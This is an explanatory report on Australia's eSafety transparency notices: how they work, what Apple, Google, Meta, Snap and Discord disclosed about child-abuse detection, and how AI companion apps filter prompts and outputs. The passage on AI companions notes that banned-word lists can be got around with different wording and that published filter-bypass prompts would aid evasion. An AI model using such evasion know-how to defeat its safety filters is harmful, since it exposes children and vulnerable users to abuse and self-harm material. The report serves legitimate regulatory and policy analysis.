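# Compelled transparency notices as a source of safety information about AI firms

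## What a transparency notice is and how it works

A transparency notice is a written order that requires a technology company to answer set questions about how it protects the people who use its service. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has sent such notices since 2022. ("eSafety" refers to both the regulator and its office, which Julie Inman Grant heads.) Recipients include Apple, Google, Meta, X and, since October 2025, companies that run AI chatbots. A notice may ask how many people a company employs to deal with abuse, which parts of a service it scans for illegal images, or how it responds when a user's messages point to self-harm. eSafety then publishes a summary of the answers.

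The power to issue transparency notices comes from Part 4 of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021*. Much of the Act deals with individual pieces of content. If someone complains about the bullying of a child, the abuse of an adult or an intimate image posted without consent, eSafety can order the service to remove the material, normally within 24 hours. Part 4 deals with the systems that services use. It allows the Minister for Communications to set the Basic Online Safety Expectations (the Expectations), a list of steps the government expects online services to take.

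The first list dates from January 2022. The Act sets its core items: providers should take reasonable steps to make their services safe to use, limit material such as child abuse images and cyberbullying, and keep children away from adult content, and they should give users a clear way to report problems. The Minister can add to these items, and in May 2024 added generative AI, the recommender systems that choose what users see, and the best interests of children. The list applies to social media, messaging, email, dating and multiplayer gaming services, and to a broad range of other websites and apps, including some services that offer generative AI models.

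What is expected of a provider depends largely on what counts as "reasonable". eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025) gives more than fifty pages of examples but prescribes no particular tool and leaves each provider to justify its own choices.

### Why answering is compulsory and meeting the Expectations is not

Under section 45(4) of the Act, the Expectations create no duty that a court can enforce, but sections 50 and 57 require a provider to comply with a notice as far as it is able. A provider that fails to comply risks a civil penalty. The maximum is A$825,000 per contravention, according to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), which the regulator prepared for parliamentary budget hearings.

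A company could comply fully with a notice by truthfully answering that it employs no moderators and has never tested its chatbot for dangerous replies. A company with excellent safeguards could still face a penalty if it left half the questions unanswered.

eSafety has to rely mainly on publicity to enforce the Expectations themselves. If it finds that a provider has contravened them, it may publish a formal statement, which the Act calls a service provider notification. The government's explanatory memorandum, which eSafety quotes in its guidance, says the aim is to "encourage uplift through imposing reputational costs for non-compliance". eSafety may also publish a favourable statement, but only if the provider met every relevant expectation at all times during a period.

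The Act's binding safety duties are in separate codes, written by industry associations, and standards, written by eSafety. Both are narrower than the Expectations, covering only unlawful material, such as child abuse images, and age-restricted material, such as pornography. eSafety may use a company's answers to a notice when it assesses whether the company has complied with a code or standard, so a frank answer can have legal consequences even though the Expectations have none.

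Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026, as the online safety education site Children of the Digital Age reported in *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The new law redesigns the notice power, but every notice described below falls under the 2021 scheme.

### Periodic notices, non-periodic notices and information requests

Most notices are non-periodic. Section 56 lets eSafety require a provider to report once on how far it complied with some or all of the Expectations during a past "reporting period". eSafety uses these notices to look closely at one harm, such as online hate, or one sector, such as gaming.

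A periodic notice under section 49 requires a company to report repeatedly, at fixed intervals of 6 to 24 months. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* records that the regulator gave periodic notices to eight companies on 22 July 2024, requiring them to report on child sexual exploitation and abuse every six months for two years. eSafety says the purpose is to keep "the pressure on these companies". Because the questions stay the same, readers can compare reports to see whether a company has extended a detection tool or left a gap unaddressed.

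An information request is weaker because it rests on section 20 of the Minister's instrument and, like the Expectations, is not enforceable. The provider has 30 days to reply but faces no civil penalty for ignoring the request, and the worst outcome is a published statement. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2023) stated that providers did not have to comply. The 2025 edition drops that sentence, although the legal position has not changed.

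Information requests are also narrower. eSafety can use them to ask for the number of complaints about breaches of a service's terms of use, how long a provider took to comply with removal notices, what safety measures it has in place, how well its announced measures are performing, and the number of active users in Australia, split into children and adults. The item on performance addresses cases where a company announces a new safety feature, gets good press for it, and never discloses whether it worked.

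In practice, eSafety treats these tools as increasing levels of pressure. It may start with an informal question to a company it deals with regularly, make a section 20 request when it wants to publish the reply, and issue a notice when it wants the question backed by penalties. Once it has decided on a notice, it will not normally accept the same information offered voluntarily, citing consistency, enforceability and transparency. The Act also lets eSafety use a legislative instrument to impose reporting on a whole class of services at once, but the tally in its April 2026 brief lists only notices and information requests.

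### From the choice of recipients to the published summary

The notices that eSafety issued on 16 October 2025 show how the process works. They went to four makers of AI companions, which are chatbots marketed for friendship, emotional support or romance: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi.

eSafety has to begin by weighing certain matters before it picks a recipient. The Act lists complaints about material on the service over the previous 12 months, earlier breaches of the reporting rules, weaknesses in the provider's safety practices or terms of use, any agreement to report regularly to the government department, and whatever else the Commissioner considers relevant. That catch-all leaves a lot of room. In its guidance eSafety fills it with the size and age profile of the user base, risky design features such as livestreaming and end-to-end encryption, evidence from victims, journalists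 or academics, and how little a company has published about its own safety work.

eSafety generally considers four recipients appropriate for non-periodic notices, because a larger group would delay its review of the answers and the report. It also counts the opportunity to improve a service's understanding of Australian rules as a reason to choose it, so the recipients are not necessarily the worst performers. eSafety cautions in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* that other services may comply with the Expectations better or worse than the four it questioned. The results are therefore not a ranking of the industry or a representative sample of it. A service may still receive a notice after leaving Australia. Chub AI withdrew its service from the country on 1 October 2025, but eSafety sent the notice anyway because the process was already under way and the service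 might return.

Some questions in a notice require a description, some a yes or no or a choice from a list, and some numbers, such as staff counts or measures of how well a tool works. eSafety sends a response template, and the provider must answer in the "manner and form" that the template sets. The provider must answer a yes/no question with a yes or a no, and must list every relevant tool if asked for all of them. Because the Expectations are broad, eSafety usually ties its questions to specific harms. It asked the AI companion companies about age checks, enforcement of their terms of service, safety staffing, the design of their models (including training data and fine-tuning), red-teaming, and the handling of user prompts and model outputs.

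The notices also supplied definitions, which are important for AI companies. They defined red-teaming, for instance, as dedicated people searching a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or ways to misuse it. Without a common definition, one company might count an engineer's afternoon of informal testing as red-teaming while its competitor did not. But the definition sets no minimum amount of testing, so a "yes" can still cover very different efforts. Other definitions distinguish commercial models in their original form from those that a company has fine-tuned and those that volunteers have fine-tuned and shared.

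Each notice sets a reporting period. The gaming notices of April 2026 covered the year from 20 March 2025 to 20 March 2026, which includes Roblox's introduction of age-verified chat in Australia in December 2025. Under the Act, the reporting period for a single report and the interval between periodic reports must each be between 6 and 24 months. But the dates eSafety has published give the AI companion notices a reporting period of only three months, July to September 2025, and the first periodic report only five, from 15 July to 15 December 2024.

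A provider has at least 28 days to submit its report, counted from the day it receives the notice for a single report, or from the end of the interval for a periodic one. eSafety sets the deadline case by case and can extend it. When it questioned six companies about terrorist and violent extremist material in 2024, it gave them 49 days, InnovationAus reported.

A provider must answer every question in the notice truthfully and accurately. If it believes a question does not apply to its service, it must raise this with eSafety before submitting its answers. If it does not collect the data and cannot obtain them, it should offer an alternative and check that eSafety will accept it. It cannot withhold information because the information is commercially secret or covered by a confidentiality clause in a contract with another firm. Under section 63, a person cannot refuse to report because the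 report might be incriminating, although the section limits the use of the report as evidence against individuals. A provider that objects to the whole notice can ask for an internal review or go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions.

Part 4 contains no separate procedure for follow-up questions. eSafety can raise a doubt informally, make an information request or give a new notice. Although an information request carries no penalties, it is useful for follow-up because once a company reports a safety measure in its answers, eSafety can later request information about how that measure performs. When judging compliance, eSafety also compares the answers with information from its own investigations, academics and civil society groups.

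Before publication comes a negotiation over what the public may see. eSafety asks each recipient to mark anything that it wants left out of the summary and to give reasons. In an annex to its guidance, eSafety sets out a test in two parts: the information has to fall into a recognised category, and the harm from publishing it has to outweigh the public interest in transparency. The recognised categories are:

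- trade secrets and other information that would lose commercial value;
- other business information whose release would harm a company or person unreasonably;
- information that could affect law enforcement or public safety;
- personal information.

To judge a claim of commercial secrecy, eSafety considers how widely known the information is, what it cost to develop and how easily a competitor could reproduce it. eSafety is firmer about public safety, and will not normally publish the specific indicators that companies use to spot offenders, the words they search for, detailed explanations of how a safety technology works and where it is weak, or technology that is not yet public. AI companies could clearly use these safety grounds to argue against publication. For example, a list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's filters would help a regulator judge the filters, but would also help anyone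 trying to get around them. eSafety would receive such a list if it asked for one, but would probably not publish it.

In the last step, eSafety publishes a summary. Section 217 of the Act covers the disclosure of summaries and statistics, so eSafety writes its own account of the answers, choosing the order and adding criticism. It arranged the AI companion report by theme, with good practice and gaps under each. For the periodic notices, it offers an interactive page that readers can filter by period, provider and service.

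eSafety takes months to publish what it learns from the notices. It published the AI companion summary on 24 March 2026, a little over five months after it gave the notices. Reuters reported the gaming notices on 22 April 2026, in *Australia asks Roblox, Minecraft to detail child safety measures*, and the summary followed on 2 October, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026). By then, the oldest conduct described in the gaming answers was more than 18 months old. The periodic reports have also been slow to appear. The first covered a period that ended in December 2024 and came out in August 2025. The third covered the second half of 2025 and came out on 14 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records in *eSafety Commissioner published 3rd transparency report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2026).

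### The notices so far

By mid-April 2026, eSafety had given 27 non-periodic notices and 8 periodic notices, made 11 information requests and published 8 reports, according to its brief. A week later, the *Basic Online Safety Expectations* page on its website still listed only seven information requests. The other four are probably the recent requests to game companies for their user numbers, which the brief mentions. Since then eSafety has published at least two more reports, the third in the periodic series and the one on gaming. Each periodic notice can produce four reports, so the number of periodic notices understates how much reporting they can produce.

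| Date | Instrument | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Non-periodic notices | Apple, Meta, WhatsApp, Microsoft, Skype, Snap, Omegle | Child sexual exploitation and abuse |
| February 2023 | Non-periodic notices | Google, Twitter (now X), TikTok, Twitch, Discord | Child sexual exploitation and abuse, sexual extortion, recommender systems |
| June 2023 | Non-periodic notice | Twitter (now X) | Online hate |
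| March 2024 | Non-periodic notices | Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram, Reddit | Terrorist and violent extremist material; for Telegram and Reddit, also child sexual exploitation and abuse |
| July 2024 | Periodic notices | Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap, WhatsApp | Child sexual exploitation and abuse, grooming, sexual extortion |
| Late 2024 | Information requests | Seven providers | Age checks and children's use of social media |
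| October 2025 | Non-periodic notices | Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI, Nomi | Protection of children from sexual content, self-harm material and abuse |
| By April 2026 | Information requests | Online game providers | Monthly active users |
| April 2026 | Non-periodic notices | Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite, Steam | Grooming, sexual extortion, radicalisation, bullying, hate |

### What makes an answer usable

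Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is still unclear whether a regulator could learn how these companies test and safeguard their models by questioning them the way eSafety questions Apple or Character.AI.

Safety information is usable if it is specific, comparable, checkable and timely, and if it reaches someone who can act on it. The following sections apply these five tests to the answers firms give to transparency notices.

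A specific answer ties a practice to a named service and a date. eSafety asked the AI companion companies how many staff they employed in certain categories as at 30 September 2025, and an honest answer to that question has to be specific. The Queenslander quoted a Roblox spokesperson's comment on the gaming report that the company had "invested heavily" in its safety team, which gives a parent or a regulator much less information.

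Answers are comparable when several companies respond to the same question, under the same definitions, for the same period, or when one company answers the same question under the same definitions in successive periods. The template and definitions exist largely to make such comparisons possible. eSafety concedes that they can do this only to a limited extent, because services differ in architecture, business model and users, and a tool that makes sense on one may be disproportionate on another.

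A company's answers are harder to check, because Part 4 lets eSafety demand a report but gives it no power to run its own tests on the company's systems. In a statement marking ten years in the role, Inman Grant argued that company policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards work, and that regulators need the means to examine platforms and AI systems independently (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

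How much a delay matters depends on how fast the subject changes. If a reporting button has worked the same way for years, an answer about it will probably still be accurate after a few months. But a company that replaces its AI models several times a year may have retired the system in question before the summary appears.

eSafety hopes that researchers, journalists and the public will use the summaries to put pressure on companies, and it can act itself when an answer points to a breach of a code or standard. For public safety reasons, however, eSafety normally withholds the details that an outside researcher would most need to check a safeguard, such as how it works and where it fails.

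## What large platforms disclosed about abuse, hate and extremism

Most of eSafety's notices to large platforms have dealt with child sexual abuse, and many of the questions concern hash-matching. Software turns an image into a number, its hash, which works like a fingerprint. Expert bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States keep databases of hashes for images that analysts have confirmed show abuse. When someone uploads a picture, the service checks the database for the same hash or a very similar one. PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool that Microsoft and Dartmouth developed in 2009, has a reported error rate of about one in 50 billion, according to *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025), the first of eSafety's periodic reports.

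Hash-matching finds only "known" material, which somebody has already identified. To find new images, companies use classifiers, AI systems that estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. They typically pass the likely ones to a human moderator. Both methods are harder to use on services with end-to-end encryption, where the provider cannot read what its users send.

### The non-periodic notices of 2022 to 2024

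eSafety's first notices, in August 2022, asked seven companies how they detected and dealt with child sexual abuse. The answers came out that December. Microsoft, which had helped to develop PhotoDNA, scanned files that people shared through OneDrive but not files they only stored there. Apple did not scan iCloud in either case. Snap responded to user reports within 4 minutes, as eSafety later summarised the results, while Microsoft took a median of two days on Skype, Teams and OneDrive, or 19 days when a case needed a second review.

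In its February 2023 notices, eSafety added questions about sexual extortion (blackmailing a victim with intimate images) and about whether recommender systems spread harmful material. Of the five recipients, Google and TikTok had moderators working in more than 70 languages, compared with 29 at Discord, 24 at Twitch and 12 at Twitter. The median time to respond to a user report ranged from 5.2 minutes for public posts on TikTok to 13 hours for direct messages on Discord. Google offers other companies CSAI Match, a tool for matching known abuse videos, but eSafety found that Google did not use it on Gmail, Chat or Messages.

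Twitter disclosed that its proactive detection of abuse material, meaning detection before any user complains, fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after its change of ownership, and said the figure had since improved. Only Twitter could have supplied that number, because nobody outside the company can see which removals began with a complaint.

In June 2023 eSafety sent Twitter, soon renamed X, a separate notice about online hate. eSafety judged some of the answers incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant, but its January 2024 summary included figures for the job cuts that followed the change of ownership. X's trust and safety staff had fallen from 4,062 to 2,849 worldwide, and the engineers among them from 279 to 55.

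The notices of March 2024 dealt mainly with terrorist and violent extremist material. The findings, published a year later, cover every recipient except X and contain more about procedures than numbers. eSafety's *Key findings from BOSE mandatory transparency notices* (2025) recorded that people could watch livestreams on YouTube and Facebook Live without logging in, but had to log in to report one from within the service. Telegram had no measures to detect terrorist livestreams in its channels or group video calls, and argued that livestreaming made up an insignificant share of its use.

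eSafety found that Reddit, Facebook and Telegram did not automatically alert their safety staff when a volunteer moderator removed an account for terrorist content. Discord and Twitch had reported much the same about child abuse material in 2023. A user removed from one group could therefore stay on the service and carry on in another.

### The first periodic report

In the periodic notices of July 2024, eSafety asked all eight recipients largely the same questions. It asked which tools they used to detect abuse and on which parts of each service, how fast they acted, how many safety staff they had, and what languages their moderators worked in. The companies had until 15 February 2025 to reply (eSafety, 2024), and the results came out that August. The report gives its period as 15 June to 15 December 2024, although eSafety's later web pages give the start date as 15 July.

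The answers about hash-matching fit into a table:

| Service | Matched known images? | Matched known videos? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple iCloud email | Yes | No |
| Apple iCloud | No | No |
| Discord | Yes | No, except the first frame of GIFs |
| Gmail and Google Chat | Yes | No |
| Google Drive | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook, Threads and Instagram (except encrypted messages) | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft OneDrive | Only when shared | Only when shared |
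| Microsoft Outlook | Only in attachments sent from North America | No |
| Microsoft Teams and Xbox | Yes | Yes |
| Snapchat | Only in uploads from the camera roll | Only in uploads from the camera roll |
| WhatsApp messages | Only in profile and group pictures and reported material | Only in reported material |

Encryption explains some of the gaps, but not all. iCloud was end-to-end encrypted only for users who opted in. Microsoft matched videos on Teams but not on Outlook. Snap checked uploaded videos with Google's CSAI Match tool, which Google itself still did not use on Gmail or Chat. Google explained that it scans videos on Drive, where it stores larger attachments, so the gap was limited to files of up to 25 megabytes on Gmail and 200 megabytes on Chat.

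None of the eight companies used tools to detect live abuse in video calls, although Google and Meta did so on public livestreams. Apple's moderators covered six languages, which did not include Arabic, Vietnamese, Cantonese or Punjabi, four of the five languages most often spoken in Australian homes after English. The median time to act on a user report ranged from 33 minutes on Threads to an estimated 27 hours on WhatsApp.

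eSafety also asked for staff numbers in fixed categories. Microsoft and Skype shared many of their staff across services, so the table leaves them out. Meta and WhatsApp reported numbers as at 30 September 2024, and the other companies as at 15 December.

| Company | Safety engineers | Other trust and safety staff | Moderators employed | Moderators contracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (without WhatsApp) | 2,110 | 3,915 | 0 | 31,443 |
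| Snap | 98 | 97 | 89 | 1,803 |
| WhatsApp | 157 | 235 | 0 | 1,407 |
| Discord | 78 | 83 | 35 | 246 |
| Apple | No answer | No answer | Over 500 | No answer |
| Google | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Moderator headcounts show how much of the work companies give to contractors. They also give eSafety a baseline that would reveal later cuts, as happened at X. Raw totals reveal little about whether a service has enough moderators, since Meta has far more users than Discord.

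### Which questions produced comparable answers

The hash-matching answers are comparable because eSafety asked for the name of each tool, the parts of the service it ran on, and whether it ran on all material by default. Facebook and WhatsApp would both have answered yes if asked only whether they used PhotoDNA, but Facebook applied it to everything, while WhatsApp applied it to profile pictures, group pictures and material that users reported.

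Yes-or-no questions worked badly when they didn't name a specific tool. eSafety asked Apple whether it had done any work to "research, develop, source or implement" tools for detecting known abuse images on iMessage, FaceTime and iCloud. The question was so broad that almost any safety project could justify a yes. Apple answered yes and gave details, including a feature that warns children about nude pictures, membership of industry bodies and funding for research at the Technical University of Munich. It did not use hash-matching on any of the three services.

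The answers about recommender systems had a similar problem. Google, Meta and Snap all said that they tested these systems to make sure they did not amplify unlawful or harmful material. In a separate question, eSafety gave Google a checklist of methods for YouTube. Google answered no to internal audits, external audits, risk assessments and A/B testing. It answered yes only to impact assessments and, under "other", listed outside evaluators who rate search results and recommendations. eSafety reported as a key insight that all three companies said they tested their systems, but Google's checklist answers are more informative.

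Some of the reported times are misleading without an explanation of how they were calculated. eSafety's summary singles out WhatsApp's 27-hour response time as the slowest, but WhatsApp measured only about three of those hours. It does not log its actions against particular user reports, so for the rest it assumed that its automated tools took the maximum of 24 hours to pass a report to a human. Google Meet's median of more than 99 hours came from a single complicated case. Meta reported that abuse material stayed on Facebook for a median of 162 days before removal, but this included old posts that it had found by sweeping more than seven years of content.

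The companies also counted different things. To work out the share of abuse found proactively, Discord counted deleted messages, whereas WhatsApp counted banned accounts and treated an account as "reported" if any user had complained about it in the previous 30 days. Their figures therefore cannot fairly be ranked against each other. eSafety printed each company's method under the charts, so a careful reader can see the problem.

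Readers can also catch errors in figures by adding them up, which they cannot do with descriptions of company policy. The global numbers of user reports in the August 2025 report add up to about 11.46 million, matching eSafety's stated total. For Australia, eSafety gives a total of 374,261, but the figures for individual services add up to only about 79,800.

Open-ended questions about policy produced long answers that are hard to compare. When a company did not use a tool, eSafety asked what "alternative measures" it took. For known images, Apple listed its nudity warnings, a "Learn More about Online Safety" button and sessions for parents in its shops. When eSafety asked about known videos, new material, live abuse, grooming, sexual extortion and links to abuse sites, Apple referred back to that answer each time, sometimes adding to it. Discord described its specialist teams and partnerships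 in nearly identical terms when asked about grooming, sexual extortion and links.

In its answer about sexual extortion on Meet, Chat and Messages, Google described blocking, parental controls and ways to report abuse. eSafety concluded from this that Google took no alternative steps to detect sexual extortion proactively on those services. eSafety had to infer this from several paragraphs of text, whereas a yes-or-no question would have produced a direct answer.

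Free-text answers can still correct a misleading table. A table in the August 2025 report lists Discord as using language analysis, software that looks for suspicious wording, to detect grooming in direct messages. eSafety welcomed this as an improvement on 2023, when Discord had no such tools. But Discord disclosed in its free-text answers that its main tool was a test that ran from April to July 2024 and covered only users whose language was set to English. The test was running for only about the first six weeks of the six-month reporting period.

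### What companies could not or would not report

Apple could not report how many complaints about child abuse it received from users, how long it took to deal with them, or what share of abuse material it found itself. It told eSafety that it had not tracked these figures during the period and was setting up a process to do so. Google did not provide response times for YouTube either, writing that it lacked "readily available data". It said that it detected 99% of abuse material on YouTube proactively and removed most of it within minutes of an automated flag. eSafety said in a press release that neither Apple's services nor YouTube tracked the number of user reports.

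Google's 99% figure measures how YouTube's automated tools perform on material that YouTube eventually found, which is not what eSafety asked about. It doesn't show how long people wait after reporting a video, and it excludes material that neither the tools nor users noticed.

Both companies also withheld staff figures, saying they had no data for the individual categories. Apple added that it embeds responsibility for safety in product teams throughout the company. That may well be true, but readers still cannot tell even roughly how many safety engineers Apple has.

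Some of the missing numbers were needed to judge whether a safety feature works. Apple's nudity warning, Communication Safety, blurs pictures and offers help before a child opens or sends them. eSafety asked what proportion of Australian users aged 13 to 17 had the feature switched on, and how many of them went ahead despite a warning. Apple replied that, to protect privacy, its systems did not let it determine those users' ages. It planned to collect better figures later in 2025, including how often people tap to view a blurred image.

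Other companies did have such figures, some of them unflattering. Meta disclosed that fewer than 1% of Facebook users aged 13 to 17, and about 1% of those on Instagram, had parental supervision enabled. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* includes Snap's results for the warnings it sends teenagers when a potentially risky account contacts them. In Australia, 99.64% clicked through to see the message, while 0.30% clicked the option to report or block the sender. A description of the feature without these results would have made it sound far more protective.

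"We do not track this" is a useful answer, because a company that does not measure how long it takes to handle complaints cannot know whether it is getting slower. Apple's plan to start measuring also suggests that a question can lead a company to collect information it did not have before, although only a later report can show whether Apple did.

### What repeating the questions adds

The second periodic report, published in February 2026, covered January to June 2025, and the third covered the rest of that year. Both were based on questions to the same companies about the same harms, except that Skype dropped out after it closed in May 2025.

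In the 2023 round, Discord told eSafety that it did not block links to known abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, keeps a list of web addresses that lead to such material, and services can use the list to stop people posting them. Discord joined the foundation that year and told eSafety that membership would help it start blocking the links.

The first periodic report found that Discord still did not block links to known abuse material, except in messages that users had reported, and was "evaluating" the foundation's list. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* recorded no change in the first half of 2025. The third report, covering the second half of 2025, found that Discord had begun blocking the links. A single notice in 2023 would have shown that Discord intended to do this, but not that it would take roughly two years.

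Repeated questions can also show when a company has backed away from a safety measure. The first periodic report presented Discord's language analysis as progress, but it was gone by the second. In the third, Discord explained that the tool it tried was not accurate enough, and eSafety noted that the company offered no specific plan to improve or replace it. Dropping the tool may have been a sound engineering decision, since many false alarms would waste moderators' time. But someone who had read only the August 2025 report would have believed that Discord was still making progress.

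Snap's response times are harder to interpret. Its moderators' median time to deal with a user report fell from 90 minutes in the first periodic report to 11 in the second, which eSafety listed among the improvements. But Snap had reported 4 minutes in 2022. eSafety warns that its questions and reporting periods differed between the earlier notices and the periodic ones, so the 2022 figure may measure something slightly different. If it is comparable, Snap had become much slower and then regained most of its earlier speed. Between 2022 and late 2024, while Snap's reported time rose, Microsoft's fell from three days to 101 minutes on Teams.

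No company in the series was detecting live abuse in video calls in late 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft's Skype introduced a tool that could disable the video in calls involving high-risk users, but Skype closed three months later. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had a new tool on Teams and was still the only company in the series using such a tool in video calls.

Google received no user reports of child abuse on Google Messages, anywhere in the world, during the period covered by the first report. At the time, users could not report abuse from within the service. By the third report, Google had added a way to do so, which led to a web form that eSafety called lengthy and complicated, and it again received no user reports. For a messaging service of that size, the lack of reports is more plausibly due to the difficulty of reporting than to an absence of abuse.

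In the third report, eSafety also compared the companies' answers with its own records. It had received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion between July and December 2025. Complainants named Instagram 695 times, WhatsApp 612 times and Telegram 558 times, though Telegram is not part of the periodic series. Offenders often reuse the same phrases, and AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026) reported Inman Grant as saying that her investigators kept seeing the same scripts and images. Language analysis could detect these scripts, but Apple did not use it on iMessage, Google used it only on YouTube, Microsoft used it on Xbox but not on Teams, and Snap used it only on material that users had already reported.

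Readers can also check a company's figures when it republishes old ones alongside the new, as Meta does in the data files for its voluntary transparency reports. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) compared two successive files and found that 113 of 2,633 figures, or 4.3%, had changed, 77 of them going back to the last quarter of 2020. A revision may only correct a mistake, but it shows that the earlier figure was less reliable than it appeared. eSafety could allow the same comparison by requiring each periodic report to restate the previous period's figures and explain any changes.

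## What AI companion firms disclosed

The large platforms mostly answered questions about finding harmful material that their users had made or shared. An AI companion app generates messages and images itself, so when eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi on 16 October 2025, it asked how they built, filtered and tested their AI models, as well as how they policed their users.

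All four companies are small. Character.AI, the largest, reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly active users in Australia in June 2025, according to eSafety's announcement of the notices. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion; 5% had used Character.AI, 1% Chai, 0.4% Chub AI and 0.3% Nomi. Many more had used general AI assistants, but eSafety left ChatGPT out of this round of notices, partly to concentrate on companion apps, according to Reuters (Kaye, 2025).

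### How the questions follow a model

A model is the program that turns a user's message into a reply. Each of the four companies ran several, including text models, image models and models that read replies aloud. eSafety asked about four points at which a company can keep harmful material out:

- In training, a model learns from a very large collection of text or pictures. eSafety asked which tools the companies used to find harmful material in that collection.
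- In fine-tuning, a company trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it behaves in a particular way. eSafety asked what the examples were and how the company screened them.
- A prompt is whatever the user types or uploads. Software can check it before the model responds.
- An output is the text, picture, video or sound that the model produces. Software can check this too, before the user receives it.

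At each point, eSafety asked separately about child sexual abuse, self-harm (including suicide and eating disorders) and pornography (including sexually explicit chats with children). Under Australian law, child abuse material can be written text or AI-generated pictures, so a chatbot can produce it without a real photograph.

eSafety's *Meeting with Character.AI* (2025), a staff briefing dated 17 September, mentions that Character.AI had already received a draft notice. The company therefore knew roughly what eSafety would ask almost two weeks before the July to September reporting period ended. That gave it time to gather data, and also to change a practice before 30 September, the date for which eSafety requested staff numbers.

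The briefing also lists what eSafety already knew about Character.AI. The company relied on users to declare their own age, showed them a reminder after an hour of use, gave parents reports on their teenagers' activity, and displayed a suicide helpline when someone typed certain phrases. So the notice mainly added staff numbers, the mix of models, the coverage of the company's filters, and some detail on how it treated people who asked for abuse material.

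### Checks on prompts and outputs

The companies had to say on which of their models they checked prompts and outputs. eSafety published the answers as shares of each company's models:

| Models with checks | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: new child abuse material | 100% | 33%, plus 11% that an outside host checked | 56% | 67% |
| Prompts: self-harm and pornography | 100% | 33%, plus 11% that an outside host checked | 0% | 50% |
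| Outputs: new child abuse material | 89% | 22% | 0% | 50% |
| Outputs: self-harm | 89% | 22% | 0% | 17% or 83% |
| Outputs: pornography | 89% | 22% | 0% | 33% or 67% |
| Models where eSafety expected no output checks | 11% | 67% | 11% | 0% |

Chub AI ran no checks on its models' output. It told eSafety that it relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to generate adult content. It also did not check prompts for self-harm, so no software outside the model would have detected a user writing about suicide. To catch requests for new child abuse material, it used only a list of banned words and phrases, which it applied to 56% of its models. People can get around such a list by using different words.

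These answers from Chub AI identify a stage, a type of harm and a share of models, which is specific enough for an engineer to know what to fix. They are also easier to believe than a favourable answer, because a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own safeguards.

Chai's percentages overstate the gaps in its safety checks. eSafety did not expect Chai to check outputs on two thirds of its models, mostly because of the kind of model they were, such as those that only turn text into speech. Chai checked outputs on two thirds of the rest. It also had no prompt checks on 22% of its models. These were probably audio models, because eSafety's key findings criticise the company only for missing output checks on text, image and video models.

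Two of Nomi's figures are uncertain because eSafety contradicts itself. In the main text, eSafety states that Nomi had no output checks for self-harm on 17% of its models and none for pornography on 33%. In its description of the accompanying chart, it gives those percentages as the shares of models that did have checks. Readers cannot tell which version is right. Either way, Nomi's checks were incomplete, since its main in-house model had no output check for pornography and the company did not check prompts to its in-house model for self-harm.

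Character.AI reported having classifiers on the outputs of every model where eSafety expected them. That was the best answer of the four companies, but it covers only where classifiers are used, not how well they work. A classifier that misses half of what it should catch would get the same 89% as one that misses almost nothing, and no company gave eSafety a numerical error rate.

### What happened after a check

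Character.AI directed users to support when a message matched a list of terms related to suicide or self-harm. In its version for under-18s, it also ran a classifier on the model's replies and showed the same support information if the classifier flagged one.

eSafety's account of Chai is again inconsistent. One of its key findings is that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in prompts. Later in the same document, eSafety reports Chai's explanation that it sent flagged messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety may have decided that these resources did not count as directing users to help, or it may have overlooked Chai's answer. It is impossible to tell which without the wording that Chai's users saw.

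All four companies told eSafety they did not use sentiment analysis, software that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Chai said it deliberately avoided the technique because users write fiction with its characters, and a sad scene in a story does not mean the user needs help. It used a classifier meant to identify what the user wants from the conversation. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress by itself.

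Chai's explanation names a different tool that somebody could test. Nomi's leaves only the model's replies to test, and Nomi provided no evidence about those. A table showing four "no" answers would have hidden this difference. eSafety could have avoided the problem by asking what proportion of messages expressing suicidal thoughts led to an offer of help, and leaving the choice of technique to the companies.

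Chub AI had the weakest filters but described the strongest response to people who uploaded child abuse images. It removed the image, reported it to an enforcement authority, told the user the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account. Nomi told users who requested such images to stop, and suspended them for seven days if they kept trying. eSafety did not consider this appropriate for unlawful material.

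Character.AI reported known abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when it detected them in prompts, but it did not report new abuse material in prompts. It banned or suspended users when it detected new material in a model's output, but not when it detected it in a prompt, so a user whose request the filter stopped could keep the account and try again. The company's other answers were mostly reassuring, and eSafety found this gap because it asked about prompts and outputs separately.

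eSafety wrote in its report that neither Chai nor Nomi "stated that they reported" abuse material to an enforcement authority or to the Center. In its press release, eSafety went further and said that the companies did not report it. The stronger claim may be true, but a company's failure to mention reporting in a written answer is weaker evidence than a statement that it made no reports.

### Training on users' conversations

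Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all fine-tuned their models on users' conversations. They used each person's chats to adapt that person's companion, and everyone's chats to help shape future models. If the conversations include sexual chats with children or encouragement of self-harm, a model can learn to produce similar content.

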